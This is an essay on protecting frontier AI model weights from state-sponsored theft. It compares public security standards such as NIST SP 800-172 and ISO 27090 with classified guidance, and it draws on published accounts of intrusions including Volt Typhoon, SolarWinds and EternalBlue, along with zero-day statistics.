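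ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that the appropriate protections depend on the security goal. A provider that aims to stop foreign intelligence services has committed itself to much more than one that aims to stop criminals and dishonest staff, and the provider makes the first judgement about which attackers to name. Signatories also recognise in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", which is a more demanding test than ETSI's "proportionate". But a company can only adopt methods it knows about, and the most capable attackers in the SL5 draft are years ahead of what is public.

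### A public document written against state attackers

The public texts on AI security are thin compared with RAND's top grades. One explanation is that consensus bodies cannot put knowledge of state tradecraft into standards at all. This explanation combines four obstacles that need to be considered separately: rival states can read the standards, members have to agree, the requirements must suit a wide range of users and their auditors, and revision is slow.

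NIST's Special Publication 800-172, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), is a useful test of all four because it is public yet deals with state attackers. It was designed to counter the "advanced persistent threat", an adversary with the skill and resources to attack by several routes, including physical access and deception, who persists for a long time and adapts to the defence. NIST's announcement, which I-Connect007 reprinted as *NIST Offers Tools to Help Defend Against State-Sponsored Hackers*, applied the term to teams that attack other countries. Four of the six authors came from MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, research organisations that also do classified work for the US government.

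The publication sets out requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information. This is government material that is not secret but that a law or policy requires its holders to safeguard, such as technical data a contractor receives for a weapons programme. The enhanced requirements apply when this material belongs to a critical programme or a high-value asset. They add to the ordinary requirements that the defence department already writes into its suppliers' contracts.

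NIST SP 800-172 assumes that an attacker may get in despite an organisation's defences. It therefore combines an architecture that is hard to penetrate with measures to limit the damage and keep working during an attack. An organisation may have to get two people's authorisation for sensitive operations, store data in isolated zones and periodically rebuild its systems from a known clean state. It may also have to set up decoys, which are fake systems that attract and expose intruders, or feed intruders false information. ETSI requires neither decoys nor a second person's authorisation.

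NIST completed a revised edition of SP 800-172 in May 2026 (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026). Because NIST does not put its texts to a vote, SP 800-172 is evidence of what a public document can contain, but not of what a committee of companies and countries would accept.

### Rival states can read the text and the reasons

Under ISO's rules, its national members, including China's, receive the drafts and the comments on them. Outsiders can often read the drafts too. The German standards institute sold the draft of ISO/IEC 27090 (2025) at prices starting from 74.40 euros, and a public enquiry was open until July 2025. Secrecy rules prohibit an agency's delegate from presenting a secret source to people without clearances, however sympathetic they may be.

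Openness need not keep threat-based requirements out of a public document, because the document can state a requirement without describing the threat behind it. NIST's drafts are just as open, and it posts the comments it receives with the senders' names. Ross and Pillitteri (2025), in the final draft of the revision, still list "the latest threat intelligence" and data from real attacks among their reasons for new requirements. They do not identify the intelligence, which need not have been secret, since commercial firms also sell threat intelligence. The draft explicitly gives no guidance on the threats or attack scenarios that would justify a requirement, and neither did the 2021 edition.

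A public standard can include security measures that still work when attackers know about them. If sensitive commands need two people's approval, an intruder who knows this still has to deceive or recruit a second person. An intruder who knows that a network contains decoys may still not know which machines they are. A public standard cannot usefully describe the traces left by a particular intelligence service's hacking tool, because the service would change the tool as soon as it read the description.

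### Members have to agree

ISO and IEC's definition of consensus requires the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned ...". It does not require members to prove that a measure is necessary. Delegates could accept a proposal on trust, and may well do so when the measure is cheap and obviously sensible.

Delegates are less willing to accept a measure on trust when it is expensive. A delegate whose company would have to pay for it will want to know why it is needed, and it is hard to reconcile conflicting arguments when one side cannot state its own. ISO delegates have rejected ciphers that the NSA designed and did not fully explain. The rules let delegates block a proposal, and by habit they also demand reasons for it. This habit is healthy, because any member with a hidden motive could exploit a committee that accepted unexplained requirements.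 The history of EN 304 223 shows that a text backed by an intelligence agency can pass through a consensus body almost unchanged, although few companies had reason to fight that text.

NIST does not need such agreement. Requirements have to be justified later, when a federal agency decides which ones to put in a contract. Pillitteri and Ross expect each agency to select requirements based on its mission and continuing risk assessments, and do not expect any agency to select them all. Those assessments could rest on secret reporting that the contractor never sees. The contractor can refuse the contract but has no vote on its requirements. SP 800-172 thus avoids the obstacle by relying on the government's power as a customer, which ISO and ETSI do not have.

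### Requirements have to suit most users and ordinary auditors

A standard that covers every organisation using AI cannot demand what only a few of them need. ETSI, ISO and the British government all chose such broad audiences, and phrases like "proportionate protections" are the predictable result. No rule prevents ETSI from writing a second, stricter standard for the handful of companies with the most valuable model weights. But experts from companies do much of the drafting, and few employers would pay them to spend years on a document with perhaps a dozen users, some of whom would not want it.

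NIST limited the enhanced requirements to the parts of a contractor's system that handle or protect the critical information or, in the revised draft, offer a direct route to it. A contractor can isolate those parts to keep the cost down. Many requirements also leave details blank. For example, the first one in the revised draft requires two people to authorise certain commands or actions but does not list them. The agency specifies them, and if it does not, the contractor must. The 2021 edition also let contractors substitute an equally effective measure.

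Assessors can also check these requirements. In May 2026 NIST issued assessment procedures together with the revised text. The law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* reports that the US defence department had already chosen some requirements from an earlier edition for Level 3 of its certification programme for suppliers. An assessor can therefore confirm that measures against state attackers are in place. For example, given a list of commands, the assessor can try to run each one alone and see whether the system refuses. Without knowing how foreign intelligence services work, the assessor will find it much harder to tell whether the list contains the right commands, or whether the measures together would stop such a service.

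AI companies fall largely outside this arrangement. The requirements protect the government's information, which does not include a laboratory's own weights, even if a foreign intelligence service wants them. Without a contract that covers the weights, a laboratory may follow SP 800-172 voluntarily, but it then chooses which requirements to apply and sets the values the standard leaves blank. The EU code gives providers much the same freedom when they set their security goal.

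### Revision takes years

ISO's information security subcommittee began work on 27090 in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and did not publish it until October 2026. In *AI security standard 27090*, ISO27001security attributes the delay to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree. That is surely part of it, but ETSI took only eleven months, including the vote, to turn the British code into a European Standard. Starting with a finished text made a large difference.

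NIST holds no votes, but it has not been faster. More than five years passed between the two editions of SP 800-172. NIST (2025) dates the first draft of the revision to November 2024, so going from that draft to final publication alone took a year and a half. The AI overlays are also late. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026. In October, its project page still listed no draft. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

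Rules require some of the delay, such as the periods for public comment and voting. Much of the rest depends on how many people work on a text and how much of it they have to write from scratch. Standards bodies could move faster by paying for more staff or revising one part at a time.

The slowness of public standards also matters more for some requirements than for others. NIST listed two-person authorisation, isolated storage and deception among the essential elements in 2021, and the 2025 draft still included all three. A warning about a specific flaw could be useless within weeks, once the manufacturer has fixed it or attackers have moved on to another. Public standards are therefore poorly suited to such warnings, whether or not the warnings are secret.

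### What a committee could still write

Suppose again that the NSA knows of an unpublished flaw in a component common in large data centres. No consensus body can tell companies to replace that component, because the instruction would reveal the flaw. This limit follows from the rules on both secrecy and participation. A committee that doesn't know about the flaw could still require developers to assume that an attacker may control any one component, and to design their systems so that controlling it is not enough to copy the weights. SP 800-172 already contains similar requirements.

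ETSI and ISO have not written such a requirement for model weights, mostly because they write for a broad audience, their members would bear the cost, and they usually aim for a minimum. All three could change if governments or large customers began to demand more. The draft SL5 standard is an attempt to write such a requirement outside the formal standards bodies. Even then, nobody could know whether its general measures cover the methods that state intelligence services use now until someone with secret knowledge of those methods compared the two.

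## Four views on where the requirements should come from

People who work on AI security disagree about how much reviewers with classified knowledge would add to public standards. Some think they would add little, because states mostly break in through publicly known weaknesses. Others want intelligence agencies to write or test the requirements for the most valuable systems. Many cryptographers and civil-liberties advocates distrust any requirement whose reasons are secret. Several lawmakers and policy writers favor public requirements for everyone and additional classified ones for a few. Some people hold more than one of these views.

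### Public good practice does the most good

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber-security agencies warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they asked organisations to disconnect systems that outsiders do not need to reach, install security updates faster, deal with software that its makers no longer support, limit who can use critical systems, and rehearse their response to a breach. They admitted that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent", and expected success to come from "getting the basics right".

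The signatories included the NSA's cybersecurity director, David Imbordino, and the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne. Both can draw on secret reporting about foreign services, yet they put the basics first. The signatories also expected attackers to use zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker does not know about or has not had time to fix. They recommended two measures that don't require the defender to know the flaw in advance: using several layers of defence, so that one failure is not decisive, and containing a breach quickly.

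The agency heads were writing for the whole economy about attacks that AI makes easier, and did not specifically discuss protecting AI models. In *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, Regan quotes Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who thinks large corporations are better prepared than small and medium-sized businesses, which she says will be "like sitting ducks". Help with updates and passwords would benefit those smaller businesses more than secret information would.

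Rob Joyce made a similar case from the attacker's side in January 2016, when he was chief of Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. He had previously been deputy director of the part of the agency that defended national security systems, according to the conference page for his talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016). He told the audience that on any large network "persistence and focus will get you in" without a zero-day (Kerner, 2016, *NSA Gives Advice on Defending Against Nation-State Attackers*).

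Joyce divided an intrusion into stages. The attacker studies the target, gets into one machine, secures lasting access and installs tools. The first machine rarely holds what the attacker wants, so he moves through the network until he finds it, then copies it out. A defender can interrupt him at any stage. Switching off unused services leaves less to attack, prompt updates close known flaws, and automatic safeguards help when an employee clicks on a malicious link. Two-factor login and monitoring user accounts for odd behaviour make it harder for the attacker to move around with a stolen password. Joyce added that his unit often understood a network better than its owners did, and he urged owners to learn what was actually running on theirs.

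Two years later another NSA official, David Hogue, said that the agency's operational teams had not responded to a zero-day in over 24 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Claims Attack Tactics Rarely Change*. According to the magazine's *NSA Weighs In on SOC Defense*, he also said that three basic practices would have prevented 93 per cent of the incidents in 2017: allowing only approved programs to run, limiting access by role and using two-factor login.

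Applied to AI companies, the argument runs:

1. State attackers mostly exploit weaknesses that are already public and that known measures would fix.
2. An attacker with a secret way in still has to move through the network and get the data out, and ordinary measures can stop or expose him there.
3. Most organisations have not applied these measures thoroughly.
4. Therefore, requirements should come from public good practice, and most of the effort should go into making organisations follow it.

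The second premise matters most for an AI laboratory. A thief who has an unpublished flaw in a server must still find the machines that hold the weights, get permission to read the weights, and move terabytes of data out of the building unnoticed. If public measures can stop him at one of those points, a standards committee can write the requirement and an ordinary auditor can check it.

### Only the agencies know the most capable attackers

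Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's report on model weights, focuses instead on AI systems that are a powerful state's top-priority target. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay published by the American think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo argues that companies will not protect such systems adequately on their own, because much of the damage from an attack would fall on others and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that do not.

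Those are good reasons for the government to act, but it could do so through subsidies or laws without revealing any secrets. The case for involving the intelligence agencies in particular rests on what Nevo wants them to contribute to a two-to-three-year national programme. The NSA would help refine methods of finding flaws in AI companies' software and share those methods. The government would license or release technology that protects hardware against tampering and stray emissions, including some that it has so far withheld as sensitive. Stray emissions are among the subjects that the NSA's 2024 guidance covers in the least detail.

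Every three months, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would also test strategically important AI systems by attacking them. They would use zero-days, break into buildings, deceive employees and test what a dishonest insider could do with a valid login. Nevo believes that commercial testers cannot replicate the advanced techniques of state services. His proposal would also require companies to fix critical problems quickly. The agencies would report on threats to AI companies and speed up security clearances for key staff.

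Nevo's aim is "optionality", which means having the tools ready in case AI becomes important enough to national security to justify them, rather than imposing all this at once. Since no existing data centre can both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the most capable states, the government would start with small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. It would then build full-scale, government-owned data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Much of the programme is research that could be public, and only some of it depends on secret knowledge.

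Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, states the dependence on government more strongly. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that private companies "simply don't have the expertise on state-actor attacks". He lists publicly known feats of state and lesser hackers, such as reaching an atomic weapons programme's computers even though they had no outside connection, and presents them as the little that outsiders know. His argument is partly an inference that if this much is public, the agencies probably know a good deal more. He acknowledges that, without a clearance, he cannot properly describe what the security would require. He also grants that the government's security record is imperfect.

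An outsider might want an agency's help with hardware, for example. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese "trojan horses" could enter American data centres through existing supply chains. Software scans would not find them, but an agency that knows of such an operation could tell a laboratory which supplier to avoid. The public copy of the warning is redacted, so outsiders cannot fully assess the basis for it.

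The congressional sponsors of the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act want the NSA's AI Security Center to write a "playbook" for protecting the most advanced AI. Two House members from each party introduced the bill in June 2025. Raja Krishnamoorthi said it would "empower the NSA to map those vulnerabilities" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). Senator Todd Young, who introduced a companion bill with Mark Kelly, said it would give "the intelligence professionals at NSA" the tools and direction they need (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the House bill (MacKenzie, *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*). The sponsors mostly talked about Chinese theft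 and took for granted that the NSA should write the playbook.

In outline:

1. The most capable states will make the theft or sabotage of leading AI models a top priority.
2. For their top priorities, they use methods that public researchers do not know and commercial testers cannot reproduce.
3. Intelligence agencies know these methods, because they use similar ones and watch foreign services use them.
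4. Therefore, the agencies should write the requirements for systems that must withstand those states, or at least test whether the requirements work.

This argument covers only a few systems. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry working on SL5, the top security level. She said in *Security* (2025) that SL5, unlike the levels below it, will require industry and government to work together. Someone could accept that and still think the basics are right for nearly everyone else.

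### Nobody should rely on secret reasons

Joyce's talk did not persuade everyone that the NSA wanted to help. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, called the talk full of good information in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, but asked why the agency had put Joyce on stage. Kerner reported that Schneier suspected the NSA considered itself too sophisticated for the advice to slow it down much. If so, the NSA could help Americans defend themselves without losing its access to foreign networks. Charlie Miller, a security researcher who had once worked at the NSA, was ruder, and asked people whether they would trust their boss's boss on cyber-security.

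But Joyce had given reasons, and his listeners could compare them with what they knew of real break-ins, so they could follow his advice without trusting his employer. The objection is much stronger when an agency states a requirement and withholds the reason.

In the earlier example of the component with a secret flaw, suppose the NSA tells every leading laboratory to switch to a particular model from another manufacturer and does not explain why. The agency may know about the flaw, its analysts may have made a mistake, or the agency may have a way into the replacement and want more of the world to buy it. A laboratory without access to the secret would receive the same instruction in each case and could not tell which was true.

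The NSA also has a standing reason to prefer that some products remain weak, because its foreign targets buy many of the same processors, routers and operating systems as American companies. This conflict of interest is a reason to ask for evidence behind the NSA's advice, even for people who don't think it is lying about any particular product.

Cryptographers are used to getting such evidence, because they normally publish a new encryption method along with the case for its security, and others then try to break it. Mallory Knodel, a former chief technology officer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, described how this process worked under pressure in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026). In late November 2026 Anthropic published findings on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards, and a review group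 of independent cryptographers concluded that neither standard was broken in practice. Knodel considered the group's assessment the important part of the story. US agencies also reassured the public that week, but they didn't say which cryptography the discoveries affected, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, so experts couldn't check the agencies' claims as they could the cryptographers' reasoning.

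Knodel wished that commentators had waited for the disclosure, and she was not attacking the agencies. Anthropic had first shown the findings privately to several cryptographers. Someone who insists on public reasons can therefore accept a delay, as long as publication follows.

There have been similar demands about how the US government evaluates AI models. In June 2026 dozens of security researchers, entrepreneurs and executives urged the Trump administration to adopt an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks, Regan reported. The White House has since discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic for evaluating the cyber-security risks of their models, and does not plan to publish the details. In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist observed that nobody approves medicines by secret methods or tests cars in secret.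 But he partly defended the White House, because early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could be strategically valuable and a government would want to keep it private. Both disputes are about evaluating what models can do, and the case for secrecy may be different for protecting their weights.

Civil-liberties groups also complain that they cannot find out how the agencies themselves use AI. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the NSA in April 2024 for studies and reports on the agency's use of AI and its effects on Americans' civil liberties, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*. A group that has to sue for such documents is unlikely to want to accept the agency's security requirements on trust, even though the suit was not about security advice.

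The reasoning behind the objection is:

1. Experts find the mistakes in a security requirement by examining the reasons for it.
2. An agency that breaks into computers may gain if other people's systems are weak.
3. Without the reasons, outsiders cannot tell a sound requirement from a mistaken or self-serving one.
4. Therefore, nobody should rely on a requirement until independent experts can examine the reasons for it in public.

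The conclusion allows strict requirements, even ones that an agency suggested. For example, a laboratory can adopt two-person control of its weights because the public case for it is good, whatever else the NSA may know.

### A public floor with a classified supplement

U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would also require the NSA's playbook to have an unclassified portion, with general guidelines and best practices that companies can use. Detailed methods and intelligence assessments could go into a classified annex. The act limits the playbook to AI whose theft would pose a "grave national security threat".

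An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, proposes a looser division. It focuses on models that companies have built but not released, which may be more capable than any on the market. CISA, the NSA and the FBI would publish detailed voluntary guidelines for protecting these models and update them regularly. Separately, the intelligence agencies would look for foreign attempts to target AI developers and warn the companies through classified and unclassified channels, following an existing programme that gives operators of critical infrastructure classified threat briefings. The classified material would consist of warnings, and each company would decide how to respond, whereas a classified annex could specify the security measures.

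A supplement is attractive because it gives each organisation what it needs. A bank with a chatbot can follow the public minimum standard and ignore the supplement. That standard stays open to criticism, and most organisations never have to rely on guidance they cannot read. The few laboratories that expect a state to target their model weights get additional help, and the agency can revise a short supplement without waiting years for a committee vote.

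In the case of the flawed component, the public floor would contain the general rule that control of one component must not be enough to steal the weights. A few cleared people at the leading laboratories would learn from the supplement which component to replace now. The general rule would give other laboratories some protection, and the agency would keep its secret, at least for a time.

Put as an argument:

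1. Public good practice is enough for most organisations that use AI.
2. It may leave gaps at the few that hold models a capable state badly wants, and the agencies may know what those gaps are.
3. The agencies can tell a small number of cleared people about the gaps without publishing the secret.
4. Therefore, everyone should meet a public floor, and those few organisations should also meet a classified supplement.

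The third premise depends on whether the right people can get clearances. Thiergart considers the American process too slow for the AI industry and says that a large share of its technical staff are not US citizens. She also expects that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would slow research too much. She proposes adapting what the government already has where possible and building something new where it is not.

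### Five questions that divide them

Part of the disagreement is only about whom the requirements are for. The Five Eyes leaders were addressing whole economies and Nevo was writing about a few strategic systems, so both could be right. But they would still disagree about a leading AI laboratory, which needs the basics and also attracts the most capable attackers. What that laboratory should do depends on five questions:

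1. **How much of what state attackers do is really secret?** If they nearly always use known methods, even against their most important targets, the agencies have less to add.
2. **How far can public knowledge go?** People without clearances may be able to design a system that withstands methods they have never heard of.
3. **How can a secret shape a requirement without getting out?** An agency might write a classified annex, or it might test a company's defences and report only what to fix.
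4. **Can outsiders trust a requirement whose reasons an agency withholds?** Cryptographers have faced this choice before with designs from the NSA.
5. **Who can apply classified requirements at a private AI company, and who can check them?** Someone needs the legal authority, the clearance and enough technical knowledge to tell whether the company has done the work.

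## How much state tradecraft is secret

Outsiders learn how states break into computers mainly from investigators' published reports on operations they have caught and, occasionally, from an agency's own tools that leak or turn up on a victim's machines. The reports mostly describe known flaws and stolen passwords, while the tools have revealed methods years ahead of anything public. Both sources are biased, so outsiders can only guess at the mix of known and secret methods states use.

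### Operations that investigators caught

Volt Typhoon is a group of Chinese state hackers who broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States. The group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis rather than collecting intelligence, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory by CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners.

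The hackers usually get in through a router, firewall or remote-access gateway that faces the internet. They often use publicly available attack code for known flaws, though CISA also calls them adept at finding zero-days. Once inside, they log in with administrators' real passwords and run tools already on the machine, a technique called living off the land. They rarely install malware. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so the logins would not set off an alert. They kept their access to some networks for at least five years.

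CISA advised organisations to update internet-facing systems, adopt phishing-resistant login, store logs centrally and replace equipment that its maker no longer supports. These steps would have closed many of the group's ways in. They would have done less to expose intruders who had entered through a zero-day, because the commands in the logs are ones an administrator might type. Some victims were small organisations with limited security staff, and a state has little need of its best methods against them.

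Salt Typhoon is the usual name for another set of Chinese intrusions, mainly into telephone and internet companies. The NSA and 22 other agencies from 13 countries described them in a 2025 advisory. The hackers had "considerable success" using publicly known flaws, and the agencies had not seen them use a zero-day. One flaw on the agencies' list dates from 2018, and the hackers routinely got into routers that had "cisco" as both username and password. Updates and better passwords would have prevented those break-ins.

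But the agencies also call the hackers' means of entry "a critical information gap". Nobody has established how the hackers got into the networks of an unknown number of victims, so the fact that no zero-day has been seen doesn't rule one out. The agencies trace the activity back to at least 2021 but don't say how long the hackers stayed in each network. The hackers certainly planned to stay, since they changed routers' settings to let themselves back in and ran their tools in a part of the device that owners seldom monitor.

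Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many organisations used to manage their networks, and hid a backdoor in genuine updates, so customers had no published flaw to look up. SolarWinds' chief executive put the first breach as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by Congress's auditors. New York's financial regulator put it around September 2019, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. SolarWinds sent out the corrupted updates between March and June 2020, and the security company FireEye exposed the backdoor that December. By then the Russians had had access to SolarWinds for between 15 and 23 months, and to some of its customers for up to nine.

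Customers who followed the standard advice to promptly install updates received the backdoor, but other standard advice would have made it useless. The NSA and NIST had both told organisations to have their firewalls block any traffic they did not need, and Orion servers did not need to contact unknown machines on the internet. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections "would have neutralized the malware", and said it had seen this happen on some victims' networks. It cautioned that the measure does not work against every kind of intrusion and that some agencies may be unable to adopt it. Still, this is the best example for advocates of public good practice, because a general public rule defeated a method that the people who wrote the rule had never heard of.

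Secret intelligence did worse. CISA's EINSTEIN system, which monitored traffic at the edge of federal networks, drew on public, commercial and classified threat intelligence. It missed the intrusions because no defender, including CISA, yet knew what traces to look for. One failure doesn't prove that classified intelligence is useless, especially as its successes would often stay secret. But Nevo and others who want the agencies to write or test requirements have to allow for the possibility that the agencies don't know a rival's method either.

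The latest cases are harder to judge. On 24 November 2026 news broke of a breach in an unclassified system for analysing public information. Its users included the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*. On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials had become more confident that hackers affiliated with China were responsible. Its account, relayed in El Español's *EEUU investiga si hackers vinculados a China piratearon* (2026), also connects China-linked hackers to breaches of the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Department of Agriculture. The Chinese embassy dismissed such accusations as politically motivated disinformation.

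The hackers appear to have used Artex, a program whose AI agents search for weaknesses and carry out much of a break-in themselves, in all three breaches. A Chinese engineer had released it openly in late July, and the FBI had issued a warning about it 11 days before the first breach became public, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*. But how the hackers got into the intelligence agencies' system remains unclear, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether published controls would have kept them out. How long they stayed isn't public either, though it was at most about four months if they relied on Artex from the start. The breaches may have been shallow, and they reveal little about what China would use against a closely guarded network.

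### Tools that stayed secret until someone exposed them

Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. A small antivirus company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. The plant's control network had no internet connection, but the malware could travel on USB sticks. It exploited four zero-days in Windows and changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

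In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published about 50 pages of a catalogue from which NSA staff could order spying equipment. Some of the items hid in the firmware of servers, routers and hard disks, the built-in software that survives when the owner reinstalls everything else. Others were electronic implants inside ordinary-looking plugs and cables. A few of these implants let an operator read signals from a distance by radio, a technique related to the emanations in the NSA's 2024 guidance.

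The Shadow Brokers, a group that nobody has publicly identified, began releasing NSA hacking tools in August 2016. The files in the first batch were about three years old, yet one tool exploited a flaw in Cisco firewalls that Cisco did not know about. A batch released in April 2017 contained EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the NSA had used it for more than five years.

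The dates give a rough measure of how far ahead of the public each method was.

| Method | Earliest date outsiders can establish | When it became public | Minimum lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet's sabotage of industrial controllers | November 2007, when someone submitted an early version to a public virus-scanning service | Mid-2010 | About two and a half years |
| Implants in the NSA catalogue | 2008, the date on many of its pages | December 2013 | About five years |
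| The Shadow Brokers' firewall tools | 2013, the date of the newest files | August 2016 | About three years |
| EternalBlue | Early 2012 or before, going by the former officials | March 2017, when Microsoft fixed the flaw | About five years |

The leads are minimums because an agency may have had a method for some time before the earliest date outsiders can find. But the general ideas were often less secret than the tools. A security magazine had described one of Stuxnet's four Windows flaws in 2009, but Microsoft did not fix it until after the malware came to light. Researchers had publicly shown how to rewrite a hard disk's firmware some months before *Der Spiegel* printed the catalogue. Within a year of the catalogue's publication, hobbyists had rebuilt several of its devices from cheap parts. Outsiders had mainly lacked the knowledge that someone considered these devices worth building.

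Rival states may also already know a method that is secret from the public. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese group had been using versions of some of the NSA's Windows tools since March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers released them. During that year, China had the NSA's method while Microsoft and every standards committee were unaware of it. An agency protects little by staying silent if it knows that a rival has its method, but it may not know.

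The draft SL5 standard describes the top attackers as years ahead of the public, which fits all four rows. But the last of these tools leaked in 2017, so the dates can't show how far ahead the agencies are now. The leads also involve two kinds of secret. EternalBlue depended on one mistake in one product, and a single Microsoft fix made it useless against updated computers. The worm WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread in May 2017, mostly harmed organisations that hadn't installed the fix in the two months it had been available. A firmware implant relies on owners rarely checking their firmware, which no single update can change.

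### How many zero-days, and whose

Google's threat-intelligence group publishes an annual count of the zero-days it knows attackers have exploited. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023.

Google could name a likely user for only 42 of the 90 zero-days it says were exploited in 2025. Commercial spyware companies or their customers accounted for 18 and state espionage groups for 15, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Financially motivated criminals accounted for the other nine. Firm attributions alone numbered 15 for spyware companies and 12 for states, including seven for China, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026).

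State groups thus account for 36 per cent of the attributed zero-days but only 17 per cent of the total. If states were behind all 48 that Google could not attribute, their share of the total would be 70 per cent. The two biggest categories, state groups and spyware companies, together make up 79 per cent of the attributed cases. The line between them is also blurry, because spyware companies sell largely to governments, which can increasingly buy the use of zero-days they cannot find themselves.

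China still uses more zero-days than any other state, with at least ten in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, told Cybersecurity Dive that China has a zero-day "development ecosystem that includes industry, academia, and government". Charrier and colleagues think that Chinese groups increasingly share their discoveries with one another, whereas in the past only the best-resourced groups had zero-days and kept them to themselves. In one 2025 campaign, Chinese hackers stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code, which they could search for more flaws. An AI laboratory that buys those companies' products would be exposed to any flaws the hackers found.

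Ninety zero-days a year is a small number compared with all the flaws that attackers exploit. The security company VulnCheck, using a broader method than Google's, counted nearly 500 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that 23 per cent were exploited on or before the day they were published. For the other three-quarters or so, the first known attack came after defenders could have read about the flaw. This supports the case for getting the basics right, but VulnCheck's figures cover all kinds of attackers and targets, and most of those attackers are not intelligence services pursuing a top-priority target.

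### Why neither sample is fair

Known methods are easier to detect because security software can recognise well-known hacking tools and investigators have seen the usual tricks many times, but nobody is likely to have learned to look for a new method. Suppose a service runs 100 operations, 80 with known methods and 20 with secret ones, and that investigators uncover half of the first group and a tenth of the second. The public will hear about 40 operations that used known methods and two that used secret ones. Secret methods will seem to account for about 5 per cent of the service's operations, although they account for 20 per cent.

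The zero-day counts have the same weakness, because Charrier and colleagues state that their trends are based on detected and disclosed cases. They found 14 zero-days in routers, firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of networks, but think this is probably an undercount because most such devices cannot run the software that detects intruders. State groups favour these devices. Google's figures for attacks through web browsers fell to a historic low, partly because browsers have improved and partly, Google suspects, because attackers have become better at hiding. David Hogue said the NSA's teams had gone two years without responding to a zero-day, but they could respond only to those that somebody had noticed.

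Detection can also take years. In 2026 American authorities disrupted an alleged Chinese operation that had begun in 2018 and had targeted or breached NASA, the Senate and the Federal Reserve, among others. A company in Nanjing helped the hackers disguise their activity as ordinary household internet traffic, according to The Indian Express' *How China-linked hackers targeted NASA, Senate and US critical networks*. A count of known Chinese operations made in 2022 might well have missed this one, which was already four years old, and any count made today probably has similar gaps.

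Agencies also choose what to publish. The NSA helped write the advisories on Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, and could not have included anything that would reveal a secret source. This further biases the public account towards methods that private investigators can see.

Leaks are biased in the other direction. A catalogue lists an agency's capabilities but not how often it uses them, and NSA staff may have ordered some of those implants only a few times. Journalists also have more reason to print a page about a bugged cable than a manual on guessing passwords. Someone who knew the NSA only from *Der Spiegel* would probably not have expected Joyce's talk to emphasize persistence over zero-days.

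Attackers choose their methods to suit the target, so even an unbiased count would not settle what a leading AI laboratory should expect. A zero-day or an implant loses much of its value once a victim discovers it, so a sensible service tries a stolen password first. Most of the known victims were vulnerable to something that simple. If a laboratory blocks the ordinary methods, the attacks that could still succeed will use less ordinary ones, and a larger share of those will be secret. Both Joyce and Nevo could therefore be right about the same service, depending on how well defended its target is. The published cases are good evidence that an unprepared laboratory would lose its weights to known methods, but poor evidence about a prepared one. The best guides for a prepared laboratory are the few operations, like Stuxnet and SolarWinds, in which a state went to great trouble to reach a difficult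 target.

### AI systems that find flaws in bulk

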